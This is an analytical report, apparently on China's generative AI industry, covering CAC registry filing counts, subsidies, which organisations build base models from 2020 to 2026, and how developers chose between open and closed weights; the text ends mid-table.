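| August 2024 | 188 | 16 | 14% | – | Cui |
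| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 29 | 13% | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 15 | 5% | – | Xinhua |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 31 | 8% | 233 | MLex |
| August 2025 | 538 | 50 | 11% | – | CAC |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 53 | 9% | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 24 | 3% | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 36 | 4% | 530 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 60 | 7% | 598 | 第一财经 |
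| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 62 | 6% | 731 | 第一财经 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 | 6% | 955 | 国家网信办 |

The CAC is accepting more services each month than ever, but percentage growth has slowed since 2024. The number of filed services grew almost fivefold in 2024, two and a half times in 2025, and by two-thirds in the first ten months of 2026.

Some changes in the pace of approvals may have more to do with the regulator than with developers. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings, and that August the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process. The faster pace since then could partly reflect quicker processing. Approvals also seem to be seasonal, falling by about half at the start of both 2025 and 2026.

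### Who files

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the older deep-synthesis registry with the newer list of generative AI services and counted 3,739 "generative algorithmic tools" up to April 2025. Only 505 of these came from the newer list. That is 159 more than the 346 services the CAC had accepted by the end of March, and the extra entries are probably registered applications, which numbered 105 in December 2024 and 233 in June 2025. Qian combined the same two sources up to November 2025 and had more than 6,000 records. Both analysts warn that their data contain some errors.

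Both found that private companies file most of the entries. Trivium traced about 22 percent, or 834 records, to organisations with ties to the state. Its definition is broad and includes companies in which a state fund holds only a minority stake, but it leaves out Huawei and ByteDance. Qian found that private companies had dominated the development and deployment of models since 2023, and that state bodies had become more active but mostly built specialised tools. For example, Tongji University's civil engineering college filed CivilGPT, and a Guangxi government information centre filed a model for legal work between China and Southeast Asia.

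The two studies differ most over the state telecoms companies. Trivium counts 41 records for China Mobile and 38 for China Telecom, while Qian counts three and five models. Trivium's count includes ringtone generators, voiceprint recognition and smart-home assistants, all of which have their own entries in the older registry. Qian's smaller counts are closer to the number of products most people would call models.

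Trivium also looked into several models from other centrally owned companies and concluded that none seemed truly in-house. China Mobile, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek helped the oil company PetroChina with its Kunlun model. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, the electricity company State Grid announced that it would improve its Guangming model by distillation from DeepSeek's.

The number of records a company has is also a poor guide to its technical strength, because a company with many apps and subsidiaries collects many records even if all its services depend on the same few models. In April 2025, Alibaba had 66 records, Tencent 52 and the games company NetEase 37, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had three each. Alibaba's included a logistics model, a customer-service bot for its Tmall shopping site, a generator of dance videos and a helper for restaurants on its food-delivery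 platform.

### Where they file

Five places account for about four-fifths of the entries in both studies. In Trivium's count, Beijing had 1,060 records, Guangdong 735, Shanghai 616, Zhejiang 381 and Jiangsu 186, followed by Sichuan with 131. China's AI companies, including robotics firms, cluster in the same five places, according to a China Internet Network Information Centre report that counted 10,740 of them in June 2026 (The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026)).

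Regional totals are a poor guide to quality. Zhejiang had only a tenth of the records, but Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in its capital, Hangzhou. In provinces with very few records, the government is often the main customer or owner. State-owned or state-funded organisations filed three of the five records in Inner Mongolia and four of the seven in Jilin.

Beijing's share of the national total has fallen. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the city had over 200 filed models in January 2026, 30 percent of the national total. By 19 August the number was 279, according to 北京日报's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That was about a quarter of the national total at the end of that month. Beijing can have contributed no more than about a fifth of the services added nationally between those dates. Cui also reports a CAC official's remark that developers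 in central and western China were producing more models, though he gave no figures.

### General or specialised models

The two analysts drew nearly opposite conclusions about what Chinese developers are building. In Trivium's data, more than half of the records were for general-purpose AI (939) or tools that produce images, sound and video (1,114). Education came next with 222, then health with 203, while agriculture had only 11. The first analyst took this to mean that companies were competing mainly over basic technology and had hardly begun on applications for particular industries. Qian examined the leading developers' records and found that most of these companies were building for particular commercial uses. She describes companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which concentrate on general language models, as a minority.

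Much of the disagreement between Trivium and Qian comes from how they sorted image and video tools. Trivium grouped face-swapping apps, voice changers and noise-reduction software with image generators and treated them all as basic technology. Qian treats virtual presenters for shopping livestreams, which all four of the biggest internet companies offer, as a sign of specialisation. Her reading is more convincing, because a face-swapping app is a product for a particular purpose and its maker may not have trained the model behind it. Trivium's sorting was also rough, since it used a DeepSeek model to assign each record to a single category and then checked a sample of 500.

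### The rise after DeepSeek-R1

Qian found that entries for newly deployed models jumped about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and entries for newly developed models about six months after. These delays fit the time the reviews take. Companies could put R1 into their products almost at once, and the review for such products takes two or three months. Developers who wanted to respond with a new model had to finish it and then wait up to five months for review.

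The official series matches the second part of this pattern. The CAC accepted about 15 services a month in the first quarter of 2025, 31 in the second, and 50 in July and August. Part of this increase was a recovery from the slow start to the year. But filings never fell back to the pace of early 2025, even in the next slow season, so R1 probably wasn't responsible for the whole rise.

### Why the registry misses so many models

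Each model family has a single entry, so new versions rarely appear in the registry. Developers are supposed to update their filings in the older registry, but few have done so, according to Qian. Moonshot AI and other developers released new flagship models in September and October 2026, but the CAC's notice for those months lists only one service whose filing details changed.

The registry is least informative about the most capable developers. Qian found that leading companies made fewer new filings in 2025, and she thinks they were more likely improving models they had already filed than stagnating.

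Many public products also seem to be missing from the registry. By July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, almost nine times the number of filed services and registered applications combined at the end of June. Some of those products may have been filed or registered but broken other rules, such as those on content, so the number of unfiled ones is probably lower.

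### Why local governments want more entries

Local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $286,000 to $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian. She found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan, about $7.1 million, for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. If that threshold is right, it is very low; OpenAI trained GPT-3 on thirty times as many tokens in 2020.

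District documents show several other subsidies. A draft policy from Hangzhou's Shangcheng District offers up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of testing a model for a CAC filing, and up to 50 million yuan towards training a general model that is among the best in China. In Guangzhou's Haizhu District, according to rules published by the technology news site Laoyaoba, a company with a filed model can claim half the cost of running or improving its models, up to 1.5 million yuan a year. If the company sets up a new subsidiary in the district, the subsidiary can claim up to 60 percent of its rent, to a limit of 800,000 yuan a year.

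Xuhui district set aside 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to coach local companies through the filing procedure and test their algorithms regularly. The district wrote in its tender that it wanted everyone who ought to file to do so.

These payments give companies a reason to file thin adaptations they might not otherwise have made. Qian suspects that some entries exist mainly to collect the subsidy, and she warns against treating regional totals as a measure of innovation. Local officials cite those totals as evidence of their own success. The richest districts can also pay the most, which may be one reason the five leading provinces have so many entries.

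But neither Qian nor Trivium measured how many filings the subsidies produced. A subsidy can also prompt the filing of a model that already existed, which makes the registry more complete. Shangcheng's payment seems more likely to have this effect, since it only covers the costs of testing.

### How much of this is building

A record in either registry typically gives the product's name, owner, province and approval date, a short description, and whether it is for businesses or consumers. It does not give the number of parameters, the training compute or the base model, so the registry alone does not show how many of the 1,245 filed services depend on a model their owner trained from scratch. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that the CAC's figures are not counts of the models developed or the companies in the industry.

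Trivium tried to identify the stronger developers by selecting the 1,104 records for tools sold to other businesses, reasoning that a company selling access to its technology is more likely to have built it. These records came from about 650 companies. The filter probably removes many simple consumer apps, but it can't separate companies that trained a model from those that sell access to one they adapted. The selection also includes an image tool from the Australian design company Canva.

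Another 971 records had "large model" in their names. The author guessed that most of these were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek's, Qwen or Meta's Llama. This is plausible because a company can adapt an open model cheaply, but the author did not test it. By either count, the number of organisations in China that had trained a strong base model by April 2025 was probably far smaller than the registry's totals.

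The registry also includes foreign developers. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones and other devices, including Apple Intelligence and a Samsung model, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. Apple Intelligence will give users in China access to Qwen, so Apple's entry partly reflects the work of a Chinese company that has its own entry.

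The registry is much better evidence of deployment. Between the end of June and the end of October 2026, the number of registered applications grew by 60 percent and the number of filed services by 26 percent. Before July, the CAC usually accepted more new services than local offices registered new applications. In September and October, local offices registered 224 new applications, while the CAC accepted 133 new services.

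## Who builds the models: universities, state-backed labs and companies

The CAC's registry lists who owns each service but not who trained the model behind it. Ding and Xiao's survey of 26 models from 2020 to 2022 supplies much of that information for the early years. Chinese universities worked on half of them, always with partners. By 2025, companies were making at least 22 of China's 30 notable models on their own.

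### The 26 models of 2020–2022

Ding and Xiao, political scientists at George Washington University and Columbia University, read each model's paper or announcement for its developers, data, hardware and test results. They also followed discussion of the models on WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, including some who had worked on the models. They do not say how many people they interviewed. The list of developers is the part of the study that outsiders can most easily check, and sorting it by type gives this tally:

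| Developer | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership that included a company | 9 | M6, PanGu-α, BaGuaLu, GLM-130B |
| Partnership of universities and research bodies, no company | 6 | CPM, CogVideo, WenLan 2.0 |
| One company alone | 7 | PLUG, ERNIE 3.0, Yuan 1.0 |
| One state-backed research body alone | 3 | Zidong Taichu, AltDiffusion, ALM 1.0 |
| Another research institute alone | 1 | Taiyi-Stable Diffusion |
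| One university alone | 0 | – |
| One foreign laboratory alone | 0 | – |

At least one of BAAI, Tsinghua, Alibaba and Baidu worked on 18 of the 26 models in the sample. BAAI worked on nine and Tsinghua on eight, with seven in common. Foreign laboratories took part only as partners. For instance, Microsoft Research Asia built NÜWA with Peking University, and MIT researchers worked on the first GLM.

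Ding and Xiao picked models partly for their size, which favoured teams with plenty of chips. Universities surely trained small models by themselves in these years, and the zero in the table probably means only that none was large enough to make the list. The developer column also doesn't show whether a partner led the project, lent a computer or contributed a single author.

### What the state-backed laboratories did

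The Chinese government had usually paid for research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. With BAAI, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab, it instead tried what Ding and Xiao call a "big science" approach. The laboratories gathered researchers, money and computers in one place and often helped build the models themselves. Between them, they worked on 11 of the 26 models.

BAAI was the most active of the three. A nonprofit backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government, it brought together scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with senior people from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. It supplied the computing power for CPM-2. It also published WuDaoCorpora, a collection of training text that other teams could use, with 2.3 terabytes of Chinese and 300 gigabytes of English.

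BAAI had trouble managing so many contributors. In April 2022 readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in a 200-page review of research on large models, which had nearly a hundred co-authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students and given some of them as little as a week.

Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen had a narrower role. It was one of four developers of PanGu-α, but for ERNIE 3.0 Titan it mainly lent computing power, and Baidu trained the model on both its own machines and the lab's. Zhejiang's provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab, which has one model in the sample, BaGuaLu. The credit for that model is uncertain, because Ding and Xiao name Zhejiang Lab in their table but Zhejiang University in one passage of their text.

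"State-backed" can mean that a public laboratory ran a project or only that it lent chips to a private company. Ding and Xiao set out to record who funded each model, but their table has no funding column, so it is hard to say how much of the money was public.

Public laboratories have since moved away from building the largest models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory put more of their effort into software tools, data platforms and tests after DeepSeek released R1. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a suite of tests that ranks language models, but it has also continued to publish its own models under the name Intern.

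A recent project in Shenzhen shows how far the roles of public labs and companies have changed. In 2021 Peng Cheng Lab helped Baidu train a new model. In October 2026 Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) relayed Chinese press reports that a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a public institute, had done post-training on V4-Pro, a model built by the private company DeepSeek. Post-training is the stage in which developers adjust a finished base model.

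### How companies took over

Companies working alone produced 87 of the world's 95 notable models in 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Collaborations between universities and companies produced five, other kinds of organisation produced two, and academia alone produced one.

Stanford HAI doesn't split these figures by country, but only eight notable models worldwide came from outside industry. Even if all eight were Chinese, companies must have made at least 22 of China's 30 by themselves. In Ding and Xiao's sample, they made seven of 26. Part of the difference must come from the rules for inclusion, since models were chosen by size for one list and by influence for the other. But the rules probably don't explain all of the rise from 27 percent to at least 73 percent.

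Universities look much stronger over a longer period. Tsinghua has contributed to 26 notable models since 2014, more than any other Chinese organisation on the list. Alibaba has contributed to 25 and Baidu to 13. Among American universities, Stanford also has 26 and Carnegie Mellon has 25.

Four of Tsinghua's 26 models came out in 2025. Only one model that year came from academia alone, so Tsinghua must have made at least three of its four with a partner outside the universities. One likely partner is Z.ai, a company that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory.

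### From Tsinghua's GLM to Z.ai

Z.ai began in the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory of Tsinghua's computer science department, where its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. DIGITIMES dates the company's founding to 11 June 2019, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

The company took over the GLM models gradually. Tsinghua, BAAI, MIT and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute developed the first GLM, which appeared in March 2021. Zhipu AI, as the company then called itself, was nearly two years old but was not among them. It joined Tsinghua and BAAI as a developer of GLM-130B in August 2022. By 2025 it was releasing GLM-4.5 and its successors under its own name, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

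Tang was both Zhipu's chief scientist and director of a Tsinghua centre for foundation model research when the company prepared to list, according to filings with China's securities regulator summarised in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* (April 2025). The filings named no single controlling shareholder. Tang directly owned 7.4 percent, and he, the chairman Liu Debing and their allies together controlled about 37 percent of the votes. On 10 January, two days after the listing, Tsinghua and Zhipu jointly hosted a conference in Beijing where Tang spoke alongside the heads of Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team.

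The company's accounts, published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, help explain why the work left the university. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports research and development spending of 3.18 billion yuan (about $450 million), 45 percent more than in 2024 and more than four times its revenue of 724 million yuan. The company lost 4.72 billion yuan. A university department could hardly spend that much, and it couldn't sell shares to cover the loss.

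The university supplied Z.ai's founders, research programme and first models, and private and public investors paid for its later development. The company's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford HAI and the DigiChina project.

### The developers of 2026

Meinhardt and colleagues write that China's open models come from established technology companies, start-ups, and nonprofit or university-based laboratories. They stress that the field extends well beyond DeepSeek, with "more than a dozen" organisations releasing powerful models.

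Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are platform companies that already had data centres, profitable businesses and huge numbers of users before they began selling AI. Their wealth affects what they release. Alibaba can maintain a family of Qwen models in many sizes and for many purposes, whereas smaller developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

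Tencent was slow to build a strong model of its own. Soon after R1 came out, it put DeepSeek's model into its main consumer products, and only later began to release more of its own work, according to Hugging Face. It also hired Yao Shunyu, a researcher from OpenAI. Its first major release after he arrived was Hunyuan 3.0 in April 2026, and a preview of Hy4 followed in August, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks*.

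The start-ups depend on outside investors or a wealthy parent company. Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong, and Moonshot AI raised about $500 million at the end of 2025. The hedge fund High-Flyer created and financed DeepSeek, which seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success. Meinhardt and colleagues note that China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a government symposium only after the V3 model had drawn attention. They think the state contributed mainly by educating engineers, funding public research and helping to build data centres.

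The role of state-owned telecoms companies is less clear. China Mobile and China Telecom have many entries in the government's registries, but only a handful are models in the usual sense. China Telecom publishes its own language models, called TeleChat. Neither company appears on Stanford HAI's chart of organisations with notable models in 2025 or in Meinhardt and colleagues' list of leading developers.

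In October 2026 the speech-technology company iFlytek published Spark-X2.6, a general-purpose model with 293 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token. The company says the model performs comparably to leading systems, but this claim needs independent confirmation.

### Newcomers from phones, food delivery and games

Some of the latest entrants had previously done little AI research. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, an October 2026 article for the technology news site The Information, Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing language models from scratch. The closest Chinese equivalents are the game studio miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

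Hugging Face attributes this to open models making strong reasoning cheap. Companies such as Xiaomi, Meituan, the social network Xiaohongshu and the video site Bilibili had many users and specialised data but had relied on other companies for AI. Once they could study and reuse published work, it became practical to train models to suit their own businesses instead of accepting an outside supplier's prices and limits. Hugging Face has an interest in crediting open models, but the timing fits, since Xiaomi and Meituan both published their first open language models in 2025.

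Meituan has come the furthest. Its only model in Ding and Xiao's sample was ConSERT, the smallest. In December 2025 its LongCat-Flash-Chat was among the ten highest-scoring open models on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Xiaomi has released models steadily and published MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese LLM firms embrace domestic chips, speeding up AI growth*.

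miHoYo, the maker of the game Genshin Impact, has promised more than it has shown. Its president, Liu Wei, said in May 2026 that the company would invest up to 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in AI over three years. If the effort failed, he added, it would at least have made a big firework. In September he told students that he wanted miHoYo to be among China's leading model developers within two to three years, as 澎湃新闻's *米哈游创始人刘伟：希望在2-3年内进入国产大模型第一梯队* (2026) reported.

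miHoYo's 100 billion yuan is an upper limit. Spread evenly, the annual amount would be more than ten times what Z.ai spent on research in 2025. Genshin Impact's mobile income fell from $1.56 billion in 2022 to $514 million in 2024, according to 中国企业家杂志's *“溃败”之后，“大伟哥”再投1000亿* (2026), so miHoYo would need other income or outside investors to spend close to the full amount. As of late October, the company had not formally presented its large model, although fans had found about thirty trademark applications for "Useless", which they took to be its name.

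The models miHoYo has released are adapted from another company's model. In October its AI researchers and several universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, published GameScaling, a set of eight models that take a game's screen as input and produce the next keyboard and mouse commands. They made these by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,600 hours of game play, according to IT之家's *米哈游联合清华北大等高校发布开源 GameScaling 游戏模型* (2026). An earlier miHoYo model, Glossa, passed the CAC's filing procedure in September 2024, but the filing doesn't show whether the company trained it from scratch.

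### Why 01.AI and Baichuan stepped back

While companies from other industries were entering the field, two of the best-known start-ups stopped training general-purpose base models. Triolo and Schaefer (2024), in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, named seven start-ups at the centre of the field: Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, StepFun and Model Best. In July 2026, AFP's *Los principales actores de la inteligencia artificial en China* (2026) listed only Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Moonshot AI as the country's "AI tigers" and treated DeepSeek separately.

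Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in Greater China, founded 01.AI in 2023. Investors valued it at more than a billion dollars within eight months, and its open Yi models drew wide attention. In January 2025 most of its pre-training and infrastructure staff moved to Alibaba's cloud division, and the company dropped its plans for a trillion-parameter model. It now adapts models for governments and businesses, according to 虎嗅's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026).

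01.AI's new business is far cheaper. 虎嗅 cites estimates that the company's staff of about 200 costs 200 to 300 million yuan a year, less than a tenth of Z.ai's research budget for 2025. 01.AI had 500 million yuan of orders in 2025 and could count half of that as revenue. By May 2026 its orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan. But it now depends on open models for technical progress, and competitors can download the same ones. At least six senior managers have left since the company began.

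Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, came from the internet industry. He won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics in 1996, studied computer science at Tsinghua, and ran the search engine company Sogou until it merged into Tencent in 2021. He started Baichuan in April 2023 and raised $350 million that year from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others, according to VietTimes' *Vương Tiểu Xuyên*.

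In early 2025 Baichuan cut back its work on general models and turned to medicine. Wang blamed a lack of focus. In remarks reported by 聯合新聞網 in February 2026, he said that working on finance, education and general models all at once had strained the company's staff and resources. VietTimes puts more weight on competition from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which had far more money, data, computing power and users, and kept improving their models.

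The two explanations fit together, because a company can do several things at once only if it can afford them. Wang said in January 2026 that Baichuan still had about 3 billion yuan. Z.ai spent slightly more than that on research in 2025, so continuing to compete might have used up Baichuan's money in a year. Wang also says he wanted to work on medicine from the start. Baichuan still makes models, and released Baichuan-M3 and M4, both for medical use, in 2026.

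Most of those that stayed have either a large existing business, like Alibaba and Xiaomi, or access to large amounts of investment, like Z.ai. 01.AI and Baichuan had raised large sums by ordinary standards, but neither had a profitable business to pay for the next model.

### How many can build a strong base model

In mid-2024 Triolo and Schaefer estimated that about fifty Chinese companies were developing models, whereas a handful dominated the American field. They also noted that most Chinese firms using generative AI relied on OpenAI's service, Google's Gemini or open models such as Llama rather than training a large model from scratch. Robin Li of Baidu argued that China had too many developers and needed only two or three really good models, a view that served his company's interests because Baidu expected to own one of them.

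By December 2025 the claim had become that "more than a dozen" organisations had powerful open models. Meinhardt and colleagues name 13 in their overview, but their list was already out of date. It includes 01.AI, which had lost most of its pre-training team eleven months earlier, Baichuan, which had turned to medicine, and BAAI, which was putting more of its effort into tools and tests. Replacing these three with Meituan, Xiaomi and iFlytek keeps the total at 13.

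| Group | Train large general-purpose base models | Adapt models, specialise or have yet to show one |
|---|---|---|
| Platform companies and Huawei | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei | – |
| Start-ups | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun | 01.AI, Baichuan |
| Other companies | Xiaomi, Meituan, iFlytek | miHoYo |
| Public laboratories | – | BAAI, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |

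The table leaves out Shanghai AI Laboratory and the telecoms companies, which train some models but are hard to classify. Adding them would raise the total by a few, still far below the fifty of 2024, let alone the 1,245 services in the registry. The number of base-model builders in China has probably fallen since 2024, in line with CAICT's report that far fewer companies were still releasing new base models.

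Fewer still have models near the top of the rankings. Meinhardt and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena on 4 December 2025 and found 22 Chinese open models ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Eight were from Alibaba, seven from DeepSeek, three each from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and one from Meituan. Baidu's best model also ranked level with the American leaders. Developers can tune a model to do well on this kind of ranking, so it is a rough guide, but it suggests that about half of the 13 had a model that could compete with the best open ones at the time.

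Outsiders can't fully verify that a developer trained its model from scratch. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. When a company publishes the weights, other researchers can examine the model's size and structure. An unusual size is good evidence of new training, since fine-tuning barely changes a model's size. With a closed model such as ByteDance's Seed 2.1, researchers have to rely mostly on what the developer says.

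So many organisations can build these models partly because the method is no longer a secret. At the January 2026 conference in Beijing, Tencent's Yao said that pre-training was very hard, but that Chinese teams were confident of working out anything already proven possible, usually within months. He thought China had too few people willing to attempt things nobody had shown to work, such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. ChinaTalk published a translation of the discussion as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Yao was describing his own competitors and colleagues, and his account fits how quickly Meituan and Xiaomi caught up.

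Some of the 13 builders are also connected through investment and staff. Alibaba and Tencent own shares in Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and compete with both. Alibaba also invested in Baichuan, and its cloud division took in most of the team that had trained 01.AI's models.

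## Which models are released openly and which are kept closed

Chinese developers began publishing the weights of far more models in 2025. They kept back several important models between September 2025 and spring 2026, then published two very large ones in summer 2026 under stricter licences. These decisions are fairly easy to check, because published weights appear on platforms such as Hugging Face and their licences are public.

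### Degrees of access

Developers give outsiders anything from a chat window to everything needed to train the model again.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|
| An app or paid interface (API) | Send requests and read the answers | Qwen4-Max, Seed 2.1, Kling 3.0 |
| Weights on application | Run the model once the developer approves them | GLM-130B |
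| Weights under a custom licence | Run and adapt the model, with conditions for some businesses | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max |
| Weights under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence | Run, adapt and sell the model almost freely | DeepSeek-R1, Hy4, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Weights, training code and training data | Repeat the training and check what went into it | Rare |

A company that sells a model only through an app or API can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of that control because users can keep and run their own copies. The licence determines what they may legally do with them. The MIT and Apache 2.0 software licences allow anyone, including the developer's competitors, to sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notices. Custom licences are usually nearly as permissive but set extra conditions for certain businesses.

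Chinese developers who publish a model rarely publish its training data. Most Chinese labs publish source code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. But the paper notes that most of the models it calls open are only open-weight.

Developers vary in how much they explain about their methods. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 to reason, and other companies copied the approach. Alibaba had not published a technical report when it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training data and methods as undisclosed. The model card that Alibaba's Qwen team posted with the weights gives the number of layers and the network's design but does not describe the training data.

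### From application forms to Hugging Face

Ding and Xiao found four models and platforms open to the public in January 2023. GLM-130B and Inspur's Yuan 1.0, which ran only through an API, had similar application forms to screen users. BAAI's WuDao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform did not screen users this way. All four had user agreements that banned harmful content and said the developers were not responsible for the models' output.

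Ding and Xiao thought that developers were probably screening users to prevent misuse. Some of the researchers had raised concerns about misuse in their papers. Alibaba's M6-10T team, for example, warned that models could become better at producing fake news, and recommended limiting access to any model trained on data other than commonly used public datasets.

Ding and Xiao probably undercount the accessible Chinese models when they say there were only four. Their own table lists the video generator CogVideo and the image generator Taiyi-Stable Diffusion as open source. It also lists GLM-130B as open source, although access required an application form.

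Chinese companies were still arguing over whether to open their models when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They had little computing power to spare, according to Hugging Face. Over the following year, Baidu's releases on Hugging Face rose from none to more than a hundred, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- to ninefold. Chinese companies became noticeably more active between February and July 2025, when Baidu and Moonshot AI both moved away from mainly closed models.

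The upload figures probably exaggerate how many new models these companies trained, because Hugging Face counts repositories and one model family can have many. The article doesn't give the starting numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, and a ninefold increase means less if a company began with only a few releases. Some companies may have published models elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's platform ModelScope, before they used Hugging Face. But even if Baidu's hundred releases came from only a few models, the company had clearly changed its policy.

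The releases of July 2025 are better evidence, because they were new models and many were large. Willison, whose long-running programming blog covers a later release in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), listed at least eight Chinese open-weight models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai that were published between 11 and 30 July 2025. The smallest had 30 billion parameters. Willison concluded that the best available open-weight models now came from Chinese labs.

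### How large the open models became

Chinese developers have also published much larger models than American developers have. The largest Chinese model in Hugging Face's monthly figures for January to July 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters and must be Kimi K3. Moonshot AI published that model's weights only on 27 July, so the Chinese lead was smaller for nearly all of that period.

This comparison reflects what companies publish more than what they can train. Luong estimates that Grok 4, a closed 2025 model from the American company xAI, has between 1.7 and 3 trillion parameters. Alibaba's largest model that year, Qwen3-Max, had one trillion parameters and was also closed. American companies were therefore already training models about the size of Kimi K3 a year before it came out, but kept them closed.

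Few people can run the largest open models. Hugging Face found in its summer 2026 report, *The State of Open Models*, that the leading models kept growing but small models still accounted for most practical use. The trillion-parameter releases mainly matter to cloud companies and other organisations with their own data centres.

### What closed in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Alibaba already had a closed model larger than its open Qwen-72B, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. It offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through its chatbot and API, and did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in 2025. Qwen3-Max continued this practice in September 2025, so *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) is wrong to call it Alibaba's "first major model to launch without open weights" and to date the company's retreat from open release to that month.

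The bigger change came in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba stopped publishing some of the models below its flagship. In about three days it launched three models available only through its API: an image generator; Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media; and Qwen3.6-Plus, which is designed to carry out tasks. Alibaba had published its first Qwen-Image model and versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video generator, WAN, under Apache 2.0, but it did not publish WAN 2.5, 2.6 or 2.7. Alibaba had not released the WAN 2.5 weights by April, although more than 100 developers had supported a GitHub request for them.

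Other companies were doing the same. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, written that spring, reports that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed and that two of the best video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 from the short-video company Kuaishou, were closed. The flagship language models of Tencent and Baidu were closed too.

Alibaba kept publishing some models openly. Qwen's release list includes an 80-billion-parameter model from September 2025, a 397-billion-parameter one from February 2026, and three smaller ones from eight days later. The company also published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same generation as the closed Qwen3.6-Plus. But the largest open Qwen model of February was smaller than the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba had published in July 2025. Over the same period, its closed models reached a trillion parameters.

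### Open again, with conditions

Two companies then published models far larger than any of these. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. A week later, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that ModelScope announced the release of the weights late on 12 August, and describes the model as the first open one in Qwen's Max class.

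Alibaba kept some features for its paid version. The version that Qwen published works only with text and always reasons before answering. The paid version also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first, and has built-in tools.

The two models also came with stricter licences than most earlier releases. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) and *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) already had special terms for very large commercial users, but the new licences changed which businesses such terms applied to and how soon.

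| Licence | Businesses affected | Threshold | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
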